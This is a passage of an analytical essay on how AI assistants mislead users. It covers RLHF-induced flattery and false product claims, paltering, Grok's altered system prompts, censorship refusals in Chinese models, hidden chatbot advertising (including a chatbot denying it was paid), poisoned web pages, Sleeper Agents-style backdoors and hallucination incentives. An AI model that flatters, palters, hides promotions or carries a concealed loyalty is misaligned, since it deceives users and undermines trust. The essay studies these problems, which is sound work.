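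An invented reference is harder to classify. Li and colleagues recount an incident in which ChatGPT falsely named an American law professor as a sexual harasser and cited a Washington Post report that did not exist. Accusations like this usually come with a source, so a model that predicts likely text will tend to supply one. The citation could be an error, if the model internally represents the report as real, or bullshit, if the model produced it regardless of whether it represents the report as real. Asking the model in a separate conversation whether the report exists would give some evidence of which it is, by the same logic as the Bullshit Index. The citation would be deception only if the model supplied it because citations convince people. Even if the claim attached to an invented reference is true, the reader will come away believing that somebody has published it.

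Flattery learned from ratings looks innocent from the developer's side, since nobody asked for it. Liang and colleagues studied something similar in shopping experiments, comparing small Llama models before and after training that rewarded user satisfaction. When a product lacked the feature a shopper wanted, Llama-3-8b claimed it had the feature 11.8% of the time before this training and 67.9% afterwards. When the model had no information about the feature, the figure rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. The Bullshit Index rose by 0.285, which suggests that the model's claims had become less tied to its beliefs, and that those beliefs had not become much more confused.

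This was not lying in the strict sense, which would have pushed the correlation towards −1. Nor was it complete indifference to the truth, because the trained model still claimed the feature more often when it was there (97.8%). Whether it was deception depends on the definition. Under the behavioural definition, it is deception if the model makes the claim to win the shopper's approval and would have made it whatever the facts. The stricter definition requires evidence that the model represented the claim as false when it made it. These were small, old models, and the experiment is better evidence that a claim can fit one of these categories without fitting the others than of how today's assistants behave.

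A barrister who presents only the facts that help the client deceives nobody, because everyone in court knows that barristers argue for one side. An assistant that did the same for a painkiller manufacturer would be paltering, or misleading with true statements, because the user expects it to mention what matters to him. In a blunter example from Carroll and colleagues, someone who wants to keep you off a plane tells you about real recent crashes. El-Sayed and colleagues count cherry-picking among the mechanisms of persuasion that can do harm, even though they also treat relevant facts as a mark of rational persuasion. The cases seem to differ in whether the listener knows that the selection is partisan and can allow for it. The model that argued people out of conspiracy theories also argued for one side, but the researchers could say so in advance without weakening its effect, which makes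 it less likely that the effect depended on a trick.

True but selective statements, known as paltering, can do more damage than unsupported ones. Liang and colleagues compared the labels on the trained model's replies with how well shoppers' choices turned out. Paltering was associated with a loss of 0.89 on their utility scale, compared with 0.53 for unverified claims. This is a correlation, and it relies on labels that people could hardly agree on. But it makes sense, because a shopper who checks a selective answer will find that every sentence is true.

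In the case of the fake safety study, the assistant would pass any test of the model's honesty, because its claims match what it has read and it has no incentive to mislead. But the manufacturer has still deceived the man, using the assistant as an unwitting messenger. The assistant's company may be partly to blame if it knew that such pages were common and did nothing to screen them.

Flattery that began as an accident becomes close to a policy once a company knows that it brings users back and leaves it in place. We can apply the test for intention from the signalling game by supposing that users were certain to return anyway. If the company would then remove the flattery, it had been using it to bring them back, and since flattery mostly works on people who believe it, the company intends them to be misled. If the company would still leave the flattery in place because retraining is expensive,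 it foresees that users will be misled but doesn't intend it. Not intending it is hardly a full defence. The philosopher Marcia Baron argues that someone can manipulate without aiming to mislead, if they aim to get others to do what they want and are reckless about how.

### Can a model intend anything?

Some researchers would reject the question about the model. El-Sayed and colleagues say that AI systems cannot have mental states. Liang and colleagues describe a similar view held by Carl Bergstrom and Brandon Ogbunu, who attribute language models' bullshit to their designers' intentions because they think AI has no beliefs in any meaningful sense. If a model can't believe or want anything, it can't deceive anyone in the ordinary sense.

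The functional reply is to define intention and belief by what they do, and leave open whether a system experiences them. Liang and colleagues use "effective intent" for the outcomes a model prioritises and "effective belief" for how it internally represents reality. Carroll and colleagues likewise say they make no claim about a system's mind or moral status when they discuss its intent. They describe a basic definition by the legal scholar Hal Ashton, under which a system intends a result if it had alternatives, can observe when the result occurs, foresees that its action will cause the result, and benefits from it.

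Learned flattery may not meet this test. A model in use usually doesn't see the user's rating, and nobody has shown that it foresees one. It may just have acquired a habit that was rewarded in training. An assistant that wrote out a plan to mislead a customer and then followed it would come much closer to meeting the test. The functional approach therefore doesn't count every misleading model as deceptive.

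Ward's definition can seem too generous, because it counts even the very simple programs in the signalling game as believing, intending and deceiving. These words lose some of their ordinary meaning when applied to such programs, but they are still useful because we can use them to make testable predictions. For example, if the signaller intends to avoid an attack, it should behave differently when no attack is possible.

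In practice, researchers also can't easily see what a language model represents or plans. Carroll and colleagues point out that a model may use different concepts from people, so researchers who inspect its internals might not recognize a plan to influence someone.

Philosophers also disagree about whether manipulation requires intention. The Stanford Encyclopedia article considers whether an algorithm manipulates people if it tries out many versions of a website and keeps those that make them buy more. The algorithm can manipulate people if manipulation requires no intention, but otherwise it might do so only in a looser sense or not at all. Michael Klenk has suggested that manipulators don't care whether their methods give others good reasons to do what is wanted, which would include an algorithm that shows no such care. This is close to Frankfurt's account of bullshit, which is about indifference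 to truth rather than to reasons. Another possibility is that the fault may lie with designers who took too little care to prevent manipulation.

The functional reply seems good enough for the question about the model, because we ask it to predict what the model would do under other conditions. It isn't enough for assigning blame, because a model can't pay compensation or feel ashamed. Carroll and colleagues insist that treating a system as having intent does not absolve its designers.

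### Where the difference matters

Blame depends mostly on what people intended, knew or should have checked. A manufacturer that plants a fake study deserves more blame than a developer whose model confuses two drugs. But the developer could still be negligent if it released the model without testing it on drug names, even though it didn't intend the error.

Laws differ on whether deception and manipulation must be intentional. Carroll and colleagues report that most US state and federal law on deceptive trading does not require proof of intent, although courts still treat it as key evidence. Manipulating a financial market must be intentional to be illegal in the US, but not in the UK. The EU's AI Act refers to both the objective and the effect of manipulative techniques. Rules that depend on intent are hard to apply when a model learned the behaviour by itself, and there is little precedent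 for defining intent in an algorithm.

Each case also has to be investigated differently. If a company meant to mislead its users, payments, emails or a system prompt may show it. To learn whether a model misleads because doing so brings it an advantage, researchers have to vary the situation, as Liang and colleagues did when they kept the shopper's request the same and changed whether the product had the feature. Neither method would uncover the fake safety study, because the assistant's company had no part in it and the model reports its sources faithfully, so somebody would have to check the study itself.

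Error, deception and manipulation need different remedies. Better medical data would help a model that confuses two drugs, but not one that has learned to say whatever pleases shoppers, which probably needs a different training reward. Disclosure rules and fines can change how a company handles sponsored recommendations, but they don't prevent unintended errors.

Ibuprofen has the same effect on the kidneys of the man with the bad back, whatever caused the wrong answer. But the cause may matter to the next person who asks. A model that confuses two drugs will probably keep doing so until someone corrects it, which largely ends the problem, whereas a manufacturer whose fake study has been exposed can write another one.

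## Misleading answers that someone intends

To mislead people through an AI assistant, someone has to influence one of the stages that produce its answers. The company that runs it can change the system prompt, a government can tell developers what their models may say, an advertiser can pay for a mention, and a scammer can publish a web page for assistants to read. Companies, governments and scammers have all done these things outside the laboratory. No one has shown that advertisers have paid for mentions hidden inside answers, but experiments suggest that such mentions would work well.

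### Owners who change the instructions

The clearest cases of altered instructions involve Grok, the assistant that Elon Musk's company xAI built into the social network X. In February 2025, users asked Grok who spread the most misinformation and read the reasoning it displayed before it answered. The reasoning included an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, one of xAI's founders, confirmed the instruction. He said an employee had added it without approval, thinking it would help, and that the company had removed it.

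In May 2025, Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked it about unrelated subjects such as baseball. xAI said somebody had changed Grok's prompt without authorisation so that it would give a specific response on a political topic. The company began publishing its system prompts. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, cite this admission as an example of direct control over what a model says.

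Outsiders can't check xAI's account of who made these changes or why. But a few lines of text altered what Grok told everyone who used it, and users noticed only because the changes were clumsy. In February the instruction showed up in Grok's displayed reasoning, and in May Grok talked about South Africa when people asked about sport. If the May instruction had applied only to questions about South Africa, far fewer people would have had reason to suspect it.

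An instruction can also have effects that its author didn't want. This probably happened in July 2025, when Grok praised Hitler in public replies after an update added an instruction not to be afraid of offending people who were politically correct. xAI apologised and blamed old code that had made Grok echo extremist posts on X.

### Censorship in Chinese models

In 2023, China's government issued regulations that require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. Developers must pass a security assessment before they release a service that could influence public opinion, and the internet regulator audits them afterwards. Regardless of its staff's views, a company that wants to operate in China therefore has a strong reason to restrict its model's answers.

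In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese and five non-Chinese models, up to 100 times each. The questions covered protests, dissidents and Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused to answer 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. None of the non-Chinese models refused more than 2.8% of the time.

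A user who gets a refusal at least knows that something is missing, so the answers that Pan and Xu classed as completely inaccurate are more likely to mislead. One model, asked about internet censorship, left out the Great Firewall and wrote that the government manages the internet "in accordance with the law". Another described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology. DeepSeek gave completely inaccurate answers about 22% of the time, but BaiChuan and ChatGLM did so about 8% of the time, within the 6% to 10% range of the non-Chinese models. The evidence for extra inaccuracy therefore comes from fewer models than the evidence for extra refusals.

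It's also hard to tell which of these answers anyone intended. The claim about Liu Xiaobo could be a hallucination by a model trained on very little text about him, although censorship would be the reason for that gap. Pan and Xu made two comparisons to separate deliberate restriction from gaps in the training text. If those gaps were the whole explanation, the models should behave much better in English, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and non-Chinese models. Chinese models also refused far less often on 30 less sensitive topics. Pan and Xu caution that none of this proves that the regulations caused the refusals.

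A newer experiment avoids some of these problems by changing only the place in a request. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked ten models for help with political activities, such as organising a lawful petition, and set each activity in China, a foreign country or a fictional place. The table shows how often the models refused requests made in English.

| Models | Set in China | Set in a foreign country | Set in a fictional place |
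|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese-developed | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| US-developed | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Open-weight community | 36.8% | 22.2% | 22.2% |

The Chinese model Kimi gave a practical framework for a petition in a Canadian city. When the researchers swapped in Chinese place names, it declined and pointed the user towards official channels. General caution can't explain the difference, because the activity was the same. The American models also refused more often when the request concerned China, possibly because organising a petition there is riskier for the person asking. That risk could also explain some of the gap in the Chinese models' refusals, but their gap is nearly three times as large as the American models'.

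The refusals also follow a pattern that political scientists have found on Chinese social media, where censors have tolerated much criticism but suppressed posts that might lead to collective action. The Chinese models refused 33% of requests to express an opinion and 60% of requests to mobilise others. Even when the mobilisation supported the government, they refused 54% of requests. But they also refused 42% of requests that only criticised the government. Liu and colleagues suggest that developers restrict more than the state's own censors would because they could get into trouble for leaving forbidden content available.

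Counting refusals alone can be misleading, though. When Liu and colleagues compared political requests with other sensitive requests of similar severity, the gap between Chinese and American models was 18 points larger for the political ones. That 18-point difference could easily be due to chance, and it vanished when they left out GPT-4o and Gemini. Frequent refusals can also look like good safety practice. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) tests whether 19 models will help with propaganda campaigns, and two Chinese developers' models seemed fairly responsible because they often declined. When the researchers tried 50 well-founded claims critical of China, such as that the army violently suppressed the Tiananmen protests, they found that some of this apparent caution was censorship.

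### Does it matter which language people ask in?

Most people outside China will never ask a Chinese model about Chinese politics in Chinese, so it matters whether the restrictions carry over to other languages. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested Kimi K2 Thinking in late 2025. The model's answers agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points in Chinese but only 7% in English, and fewer still in Spanish and Arabic. By contrast, *Controlling information in the age of AI* put over 100 prompts to three Chinese chatbots and found almost identical censorship in English, French, Japanese and Mandarin.

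These results don't necessarily conflict, because the tests used different models and questions. Liu and colleagues found that the same kinds of request triggered restrictions in both Chinese and English, but that in Chinese the models more often deflected the request than openly refused it. A deflection is easier to mistake for an answer than an open refusal is. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) likewise found that the language of a question changed how models handled it, even though they detected the sensitive subject in either language.

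Language can also affect answers about subjects other than China. Underreported China's *How Chinese AI Models Spread Propaganda and Censorship Globally* describes an audit by Policy Genome, which asked six models seven questions about the war in Ukraine. Replies in English and Ukrainian were largely accurate, but several of DeepSeek's replies in Russian endorsed the Kremlin's talking points. Seven questions is a very small test, though, and results from such tests may not hold up. In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, one striking pattern appeared with eight questions and disappeared with 32.

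CAISI also has an interest in the outcome, as an agency of a government that competes with China over AI. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) reports CAISI's finding that DeepSeek's models gave four times as many inaccurate and misleading answers to politically sensitive questions as American models did. In the same evaluation, CAISI promoted the American models as cheaper for the results they achieve. The university studies had similar findings on censorship, so there is little reason to think CAISI invented the difference. But its choice of questions probably didn't favour DeepSeek.

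Companies elsewhere often build products on Chinese models because the developers publish the models' internal numbers for anyone to download and adapt. Every copy includes the restrictions trained into those numbers, but not the ones that run on the developer's own servers. In Albergotti (2026), *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, the San Francisco company CTGT reports training a new model on the output of a DeepSeek model that refused or whitewashed sensitive questions. The new model didn't inherit the censorship. The DeepSeek model had answered that there was no evidence of camps for Uyghurs, but the new model answered that the Chinese state had held people in "internment-type facilities". CTGT tested only one pair of models, and it sells this kind of customised model, though not ones based on Chinese models. Still, the result is some evidence that censorship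 doesn't automatically spread to everything made with a censored model.

### State media in the training text

Governments can also influence models they have no power over. Waight and colleagues searched a large public collection of Chinese-language web text, of the kind developers train on, for passages that matched news the Chinese state had scripted or curated. They found matches in 3.1 million documents, which is 1.64% of the collection and about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share that matched ranged from 3% to 24%. Other websites had copied the text, so only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, and a developer who blocked official sites would fail to remove most of them.

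The researchers then trained a small model, Llama 2, on additional Chinese text and compared its answers with the original's. After training on 6,400 examples of scripted news, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original's almost 80% of the time. Other news from state-controlled media had a weaker effect. When asked whether China was an autocracy, the original model answered yes, while the version trained on scripted news answered no, citing the "people's democracy".

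Nobody outside the companies knows exactly what commercial models are trained on, so the evidence about these models is less direct. They completed distinctive phrases from state media 3% to 10% of the time, which suggests that their training data included those phrases, and they gave more favourable answers about China in Chinese than in English. Across 37 countries whose main language few people speak elsewhere, models answering in the local language also described governments more favourably where the press was less free. This is only a correlation, and people in those countries may write differently about their governments for other reasons.

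The influence was probably unintended. China's propagandists meant to persuade newspaper readers, and the developers who gathered the text mostly wanted a large amount of Chinese text. Waight and colleagues agree, but worry that governments will learn from it. A government that reads their results knows that publishing large amounts of free text could make an American assistant describe it more favorably. People who read the assistant's answer also don't see the party newspaper's masthead, which might have put them on guard.

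### Advertisers

A man who asks an assistant about his bad back would want to know why it named a particular brand of paracetamol. Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *GenAI Advertising*, built a chatbot that promoted products in its answers, to test whether people would notice. During each chat, the software identified the topic, inferred the user's age, interests and personality, and picked a product. It then prompted the model, either GPT-4o or GPT-3.5, to mention the product subtly in its reply.

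The researchers told 179 Americans that they were assessing the chatbot's personality. One group used an ordinary chatbot, another used one that advertised products without labels, and a third used one that advertised them with a small "Sponsored" link below the reply. Participants wrote stories, made meal plans and drafted cover letters for about half an hour. In the two groups with advertisements, the chatbot promoted products nearly eight times per conversation on average.

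Between 67% and 88% of people in those groups noticed products or brands in the answers, but fewer recognised them as advertising. One participant saw the online course providers Coursera and LinkedIn and assumed that the chatbot had mentioned them because they were popular and trustworthy. About half of those who got the "Sponsored" link didn't notice it, and only a handful clicked on it. (The paper's introduction says that this half noticed no advertisements, which is a broader claim than their answers support.) Another participant asked the chatbot whether anyone was paying it to advertise, and it said no.

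People who got unlabelled advertisements in GPT-4o's answers rated the chatbot as more credible and helpful than people who got answers without advertisements. Some mistook the product links for references. Each group had only about 30 people, so this is weak evidence that advertising makes answers more attractive. With the older GPT-3.5, the advertisements may have made the answers worse. But people clearly didn't rate the chatbot lower because of advertisements they hadn't recognised. Once they learned about the advertisements, many called the practice manipulative, and some felt tricked.

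Two of the researchers, Brian Jay Tang and Kang Shin, later wrote in an article republished by Inside Retail that advertisements made the chatbot perform 3% to 4% worse on many tasks. The preprint reports a smaller effect on six standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and programming, which used a smaller version of GPT-4o. Scores rose slightly on two tests and fell on four. The largest drop was 2.6 percentage points, and the average was less than one. The decline was larger when a language model judged the quality of whole conversations, and it rated the advertising version lower in every category. The advertisements therefore barely affected whether answers were correct, so a user who checked the facts would have found little wrong.

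The experiment measured opinions more than choices. An earlier experiment by Werner and colleagues, *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (2024), looked at purchases. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro have since tested the idea on a larger scale, with newer models and a real catalogue, in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026). They asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a Kindle book to keep. The software secretly and randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored. Participants used either an ordinary search page or an assistant running on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

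| How the sponsored books were promoted | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Near the top of the search results | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| First in the assistant's list, described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| By an assistant told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| By an assistant told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

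Someone choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Replacing the search page with a chat made little difference by itself. Telling the model to argue for the sponsored books tripled the rate at which people chose them, and all five models were about equally persuasive. The labels lowered that rate only slightly, and the drop could be due to chance.

An assistant that concealed its purpose persuaded 41% of people, compared with 61% for one that was open about it. A company that wanted to avoid getting caught would therefore make fewer sales, though still almost twice as many as from paid placement in search. Only 15% of people who talked to the concealing assistant reported any bias. Everyone else counts as zero in the last column of the table, so that column mostly reflects how few people suspected anything. Those who did suspect something could usually name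 a promoted book.

The stakes were low, which probably made people easier to steer. When the researchers offered a dollar in place of the book, most participants took the dollar. The software chose the sponsored books at random, so they were no worse on average than the others, and the experiment doesn't show that anyone ended up with a bad book. A paid recommendation for a painkiller could do more harm, but people might also resist it more.

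Advertising has already reached the main assistants in a more restrained form. Tang and Shin's article, from spring 2026, reports that Microsoft began running advertisements in its chatbot in 2023, that Google and OpenAI have experimented with them, and that Meta uses people's conversations with its AI tools to choose the ones they see on Facebook and Instagram. OpenAI was introducing advertisements in ChatGPT at the time and said it would not let them alter the replies. If it keeps to this, its advertisements are more like the placement conditions in the book experiment, which had little effect on what people chose, than the persuasion conditions.

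But the separation depends on company policy. Companies can easily put a sales pitch inside the answer, since a few sentences in the system prompt were enough in both experiments. Salvi and colleagues point out that AI companies had previously described advertising in chats as "uniquely unsettling" and a "last resort". Running the models is expensive, and a company that has already changed its mind about advertising could do so again.

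### Planted web pages

People with no connection to the company can also get their claims into an assistant's answers. When an assistant searches the web on a well-covered subject, the many accurate pages usually outweigh a false one. On a subject that few people have written about, a false page may be nearly all the assistant finds. Researchers call this lack of coverage a data void.

As a demonstration, a BBC journalist got ChatGPT to tell other people that he was a champion hot dog eater, a claim he had invented (Landymore, *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop*, 2026). Hardly anyone else had written about hot dog eating among technology journalists, so nothing contradicted him. In a test by the marketing agency Fractl, assistants recommended a nonexistent company in up to 100% of runs (ConsumerAffairs, *AI can recommend fake companies just as confidently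 as real ones*, 2026). The 100% figure is the worst case, and a marketing agency has some interest in showing that online content can sway assistants.

Political propagandists have tried the same thing on a much larger scale. The pro-Kremlin Pravda network publishes millions of articles a year on sites that attract few human readers, so researchers suspect that it is writing for AI models. Measurements of its success vary widely. In March 2025, NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims about a third of the time. Later that year, Alyukov and colleagues found in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* that only 5% of chatbots' answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to the network's sites, mostly where reliable sources had published little.

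The figures differ partly because the testers chose different questions. NewsGuard started from false claims that the network was already spreading, and some of its prompts assumed the claims were true or asked for help promoting them. The results show what can go wrong when someone asks about one of those claims, but few ordinary users do. In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), reporters worked with NewsGuard's researchers on 30 questions about recent Russian, Chinese and Iranian falsehoods, and put them to popular chatbots and search engines. NPR's headline called the chatbots' performance surprisingly good. This is encouraging, since the questions again targeted known falsehoods and the false stories were only months old. Propagandists are trying to influence chatbots' answers, but so far there's little evidence that they often reach people who ask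 ordinary questions.

Fraudulent shops seem to do better. Podqi, an American firm that protects brands' intellectual property, asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity where to buy products from 151 brands, and whether those brands shipped abroad or had regional websites. Landymore, citing a report in The Verge, writes that risky sites appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. Some of the sites impersonated real retailers or sold knock-offs, while others had taken over the web addresses of shops that had closed. Of the answers that included a risky site, 57% recommended it, 34% mentioned it without comment and 9% warned against it.

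Daily Pakistan's *Online Shopping through ChatGPT could lead Users to Scam Websites, study warns* reports that Podqi examined 6,795 answers and found risky sites in nearly 9% of them. An assistant actively recommended a risky site in about 5% of all answers. Podqi flagged 718 web addresses as risky, but 367 of these were inactive and couldn't take anyone's money unless somebody revived them. Questions about international delivery and regional shops produced the most risky sites (16%), often because the brand had no official shop in that country and a fake one filled the gap. Podqi sells protection against this kind of fraud and had reason to ask the questions most likely to reveal it, so the 5% is probably too high for shopping questions in general. It may be about right for someone looking for a small brand's local website.

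TechSpot's *PSA* (2026) reports that the scam-checking service Ask Silver, like Podqi, found fake shops in ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI told reporters that it was strengthening its safeguards against such sites, and Google pointed out that Gemini provides links so that users can check its answers. Those links help less than usual here because they lead to the fraudulent shop, which may look just like the real one.

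### Models with a concealed loyalty

A more speculative worry is that someone could train a model to secretly serve a particular person or organisation. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar discuss this in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), mostly for military and government systems. An ordinary assistant with a concealed loyalty might give sound advice on nearly everything and slant only the few answers that affected that person or organisation. The altered Grok prompt was a written instruction that users could discover, but a trained loyalty would be spread through the model's billions of internal numbers.

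Experiments show that parts of this are possible. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. But reacting to a date, or giving bad security advice like the chatbot in the small study described earlier, is much simpler than recognising a master's interests in any conversation and secretly serving them.

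No one has shown that a commercial assistant has a concealed loyalty. Albergotti writes that American officials fear hidden backdoors in Chinese models that could extract users' information, but that nobody has produced solid evidence of one. The absence of known cases is only moderately reassuring, since a well-made concealed loyalty would be hard to find. The possibility is worth testing for, but the argument that users' trust can be exploited doesn't depend on it.

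### Would companies risk their reputations?

Companies have some incentive not to mislead users, because they want people to keep using their assistants and competitors would be eager to expose a rival that took bribes for recommendations. xAI withdrew the altered instructions soon after users found them, and OpenAI presumably made a public promise about ChatGPT's advertisements because it expects people to care. Tang and colleagues' participants disliked the advertisements once they knew about them.

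But a company's reputation suffers only if somebody finds out. People can discover misconduct fairly easily when the answers are bizarre or when testers already know the right answer. Researchers could measure Chinese censorship because they knew which subjects the government suppresses and could ask about them thousands of times. A paid mention of one good paracetamol among several is much harder to catch, because any of them would be a correct answer. When Fractl asked assistants the same question twice, roughly half the recommended brands changed, so a single customer can't tell a paid mention from a random one. An auditor who repeated the question hundreds of times might notice that one brand kept turning up, but would still need a leaked contract or system prompt to show that money was the reason.

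Users may not punish a company much even when they find out. After Salvi and colleagues revealed which books were sponsored, the share of people keeping their book rather than taking the dollar fell by only about 5 percentage points in the groups where the assistant had tried to persuade them, from between 30% and 39%. These people had lost very little, and someone who discovered a bribe behind medical advice would presumably be angrier. Still, people who used the chat assistants were also more satisfied than those who used search, and that feedback is unlikely to discourage a company from selling this way.

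Reputation also does not deter some of the others who shape answers. A fake shop has no good name to protect and can reopen under another address. In China, a company that frankly answered questions about Tiananmen might please some users, but the regulator could fine it or shut it down, and its domestic competitors work under the same rules. The deterrent is probably strongest for large companies whose misconduct would involve many employees, any of whom could talk to a journalist. It is weaker for a small business that rents a model, adds a few lines about its own products to the system prompt, and has too few customers for anyone to bother testing its assistant.

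## Misleading answers that arise from training

An assistant can mislead people even when no company, government or advertiser wants it to. Training rewards a model for certain kinds of reply, and if a misleading reply earns at least as much reward as an honest one, the model will tend to learn it. Users have already encountered some of the results, such as invented facts and flattery. The more alarming results, such as models that learn to pick out gullible people and manipulate them, come almost entirely from laboratory experiments.

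### Why models invent facts

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues describe asking DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama each gave a different wrong title for his doctoral dissertation, and none got the year right.

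Kalai and colleagues trace invented facts to both stages of training. In the first stage, a model learns to continue text. It learns spelling easily because spelling follows patterns, but no pattern lets it work out one person's birthday from other people's. If the training text mentions someone's birthday only once or not at all, the model still learns that a sentence about a birthday should contain a date, so it supplies one.

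They prove that this would happen even if every sentence in the training text were true. The proof compares writing an answer with an easier task, which is judging whether a given answer is valid. Imagine a test in which half the statements are true and half are random falsehoods, and use the model's own probabilities to sort them, so that anything the model considers likely enough counts as valid. Then:

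error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in judging − (number of valid answers ÷ number of false ones) − miscalibration

A model that misjudges whether 10% of statements about birthdays are true or false will get at least about 20% wrong when it writes its own. The figure is approximate because it leaves out two small corrections. One is the ratio of valid answers to false ones, which is tiny for birthdays because there is one right date and 364 wrong ones. The other is the mismatch between the model's probabilities and the real frequencies, which the first stage of training tends to keep small. Similarly, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, because the number of facts that appear once indicates how many others the text has left out.

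A model can still avoid inventing facts. One that replied "I don't know" to everything would never invent a birthday, but it would imitate human writing very poorly, and the first stage of training rewards good imitation. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a stronger claim by Xu and colleagues, who proved in 2024 that no language model can agree with the truth on every possible input. An honest "I don't know" would presumably count as a disagreement too, so this result is less worrying than it sounds.

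Post-training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but developers mostly measure progress with tests that give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model is 30% confident in its best guess, guessing earns 0.3 points on average, while admitting ignorance earns 0. Even at 1% confidence, guessing scores better on average. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. On those nine, a model that always guesses will outscore an equally knowledgeable model that admits when it doesn't know the answer.

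Kalai and colleagues propose deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer, where *t* is the confidence a model should have before it answers. For *t* = 0.75, the penalty is 3 points. (The paper prints 2, which seems to be a slip.) A guess at 30% confidence would then earn 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8 points on average, so the model would do better to say that it doesn't know. At 80% confidence, it would earn 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average and should answer.

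Three of the four researchers work at OpenAI, so they are well placed to know how much developers care about these tests. The paper shows that the incentive exists, but not how many of the made-up answers it causes. Post-training reduces some falsehoods, such as popular misconceptions. Web search also helps, but under the usual scoring a model still scores higher on average by guessing when the search finds nothing.

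Test scores are probably not the only cause. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points to the people who rate replies during post-training, who often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one. Experiments by Steyvers and colleagues showed that models often contain usable information about which of their answers are doubtful, so an assistant could warn users more often than it does. But training does little to encourage such warnings if both the tests and the raters favour confidence.

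Invented facts, such as a wrong birthday, are about the clearest example of misleading output that emerges from training, because nobody gains from them. They are also fairly easy to measure, since a birthday is either right or wrong. It is harder to say what has gone wrong when training rewards an answer for pleasing someone.

### How training on preferences can favour a falsehood

Much of post-training relies on raters who compare replies. Paying people to read every reply would cost too much, so the developer trains a second model, the reward model, which scores each reply to predict the raters' choices. The developer then adjusts the assistant to produce more replies that score well. Engineers call the whole procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

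Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish three things a score might represent: whether a reply is correct, whether a person in a hurry thinks it is correct, and whether the reward model predicts that the person will think so. The developer wants correct replies, but training scores them by the reward model's prediction.

A slight preference among raters can have a large effect on an assistant's answers. Suppose a man with a bad back writes that he has taken ibuprofen with his lisinopril for years without any trouble, so presumably he can carry on. The assistant could falsely agree, or it could warn him that the combination can harm his kidneys while he still feels fine and suggest that he ask a pharmacist. Suppose that before preference training it falsely agrees 20% of the time, and that the raters, who aren't pharmacists, prefer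 that reply to the warning 55% of the time.

Reward models usually assume that the chance of someone preferring one reply depends on the gap between the two scores:

chance of preferring the falsehood = 1 / (1 + exp(−gap))

For a chance of 55%, the gap is ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20. Developers don't let the assistant pursue a high score at any cost, because it could drift into odd text that happens to score well. They subtract a penalty for straying from the original model, and a number called β sets the size of the penalty. The best compromise between score and penalty follows this rule:

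new odds = old odds × exp(gap/β)

The old odds of the falsehood are 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. If β is 0.1, the multiplier is about 7.4 and the new odds are about 1.86. The raters' slight preference has then increased how often the assistant gives the falsehood from 20% to about 65% of the time.

This simplified example allows only two replies. It assumes that the reward model has learned the raters' preferences exactly and that training continues until the assistant reaches the best compromise, whereas developers often stop earlier. The result also depends heavily on β. With β = 1, the falsehood's share would rise only from 20% to about 23%. Most importantly, the raters' preference is the only reward in the example, whereas a real developer would normally reward accuracy as well.

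By the same rule, if 55% of raters preferred the truth, the falsehood's share would fall to about 3%. So a lot depends on what raters prefer, and the evidence on that conflicts. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* cites research in which raters favoured replies that agreed with them, but *From Preference Data to Personalization*, discussed in the section on friendliness, found raters' preferences largely appropriate and blamed the rubric used to judge replies.

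### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

The best-documented public failure of such training is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

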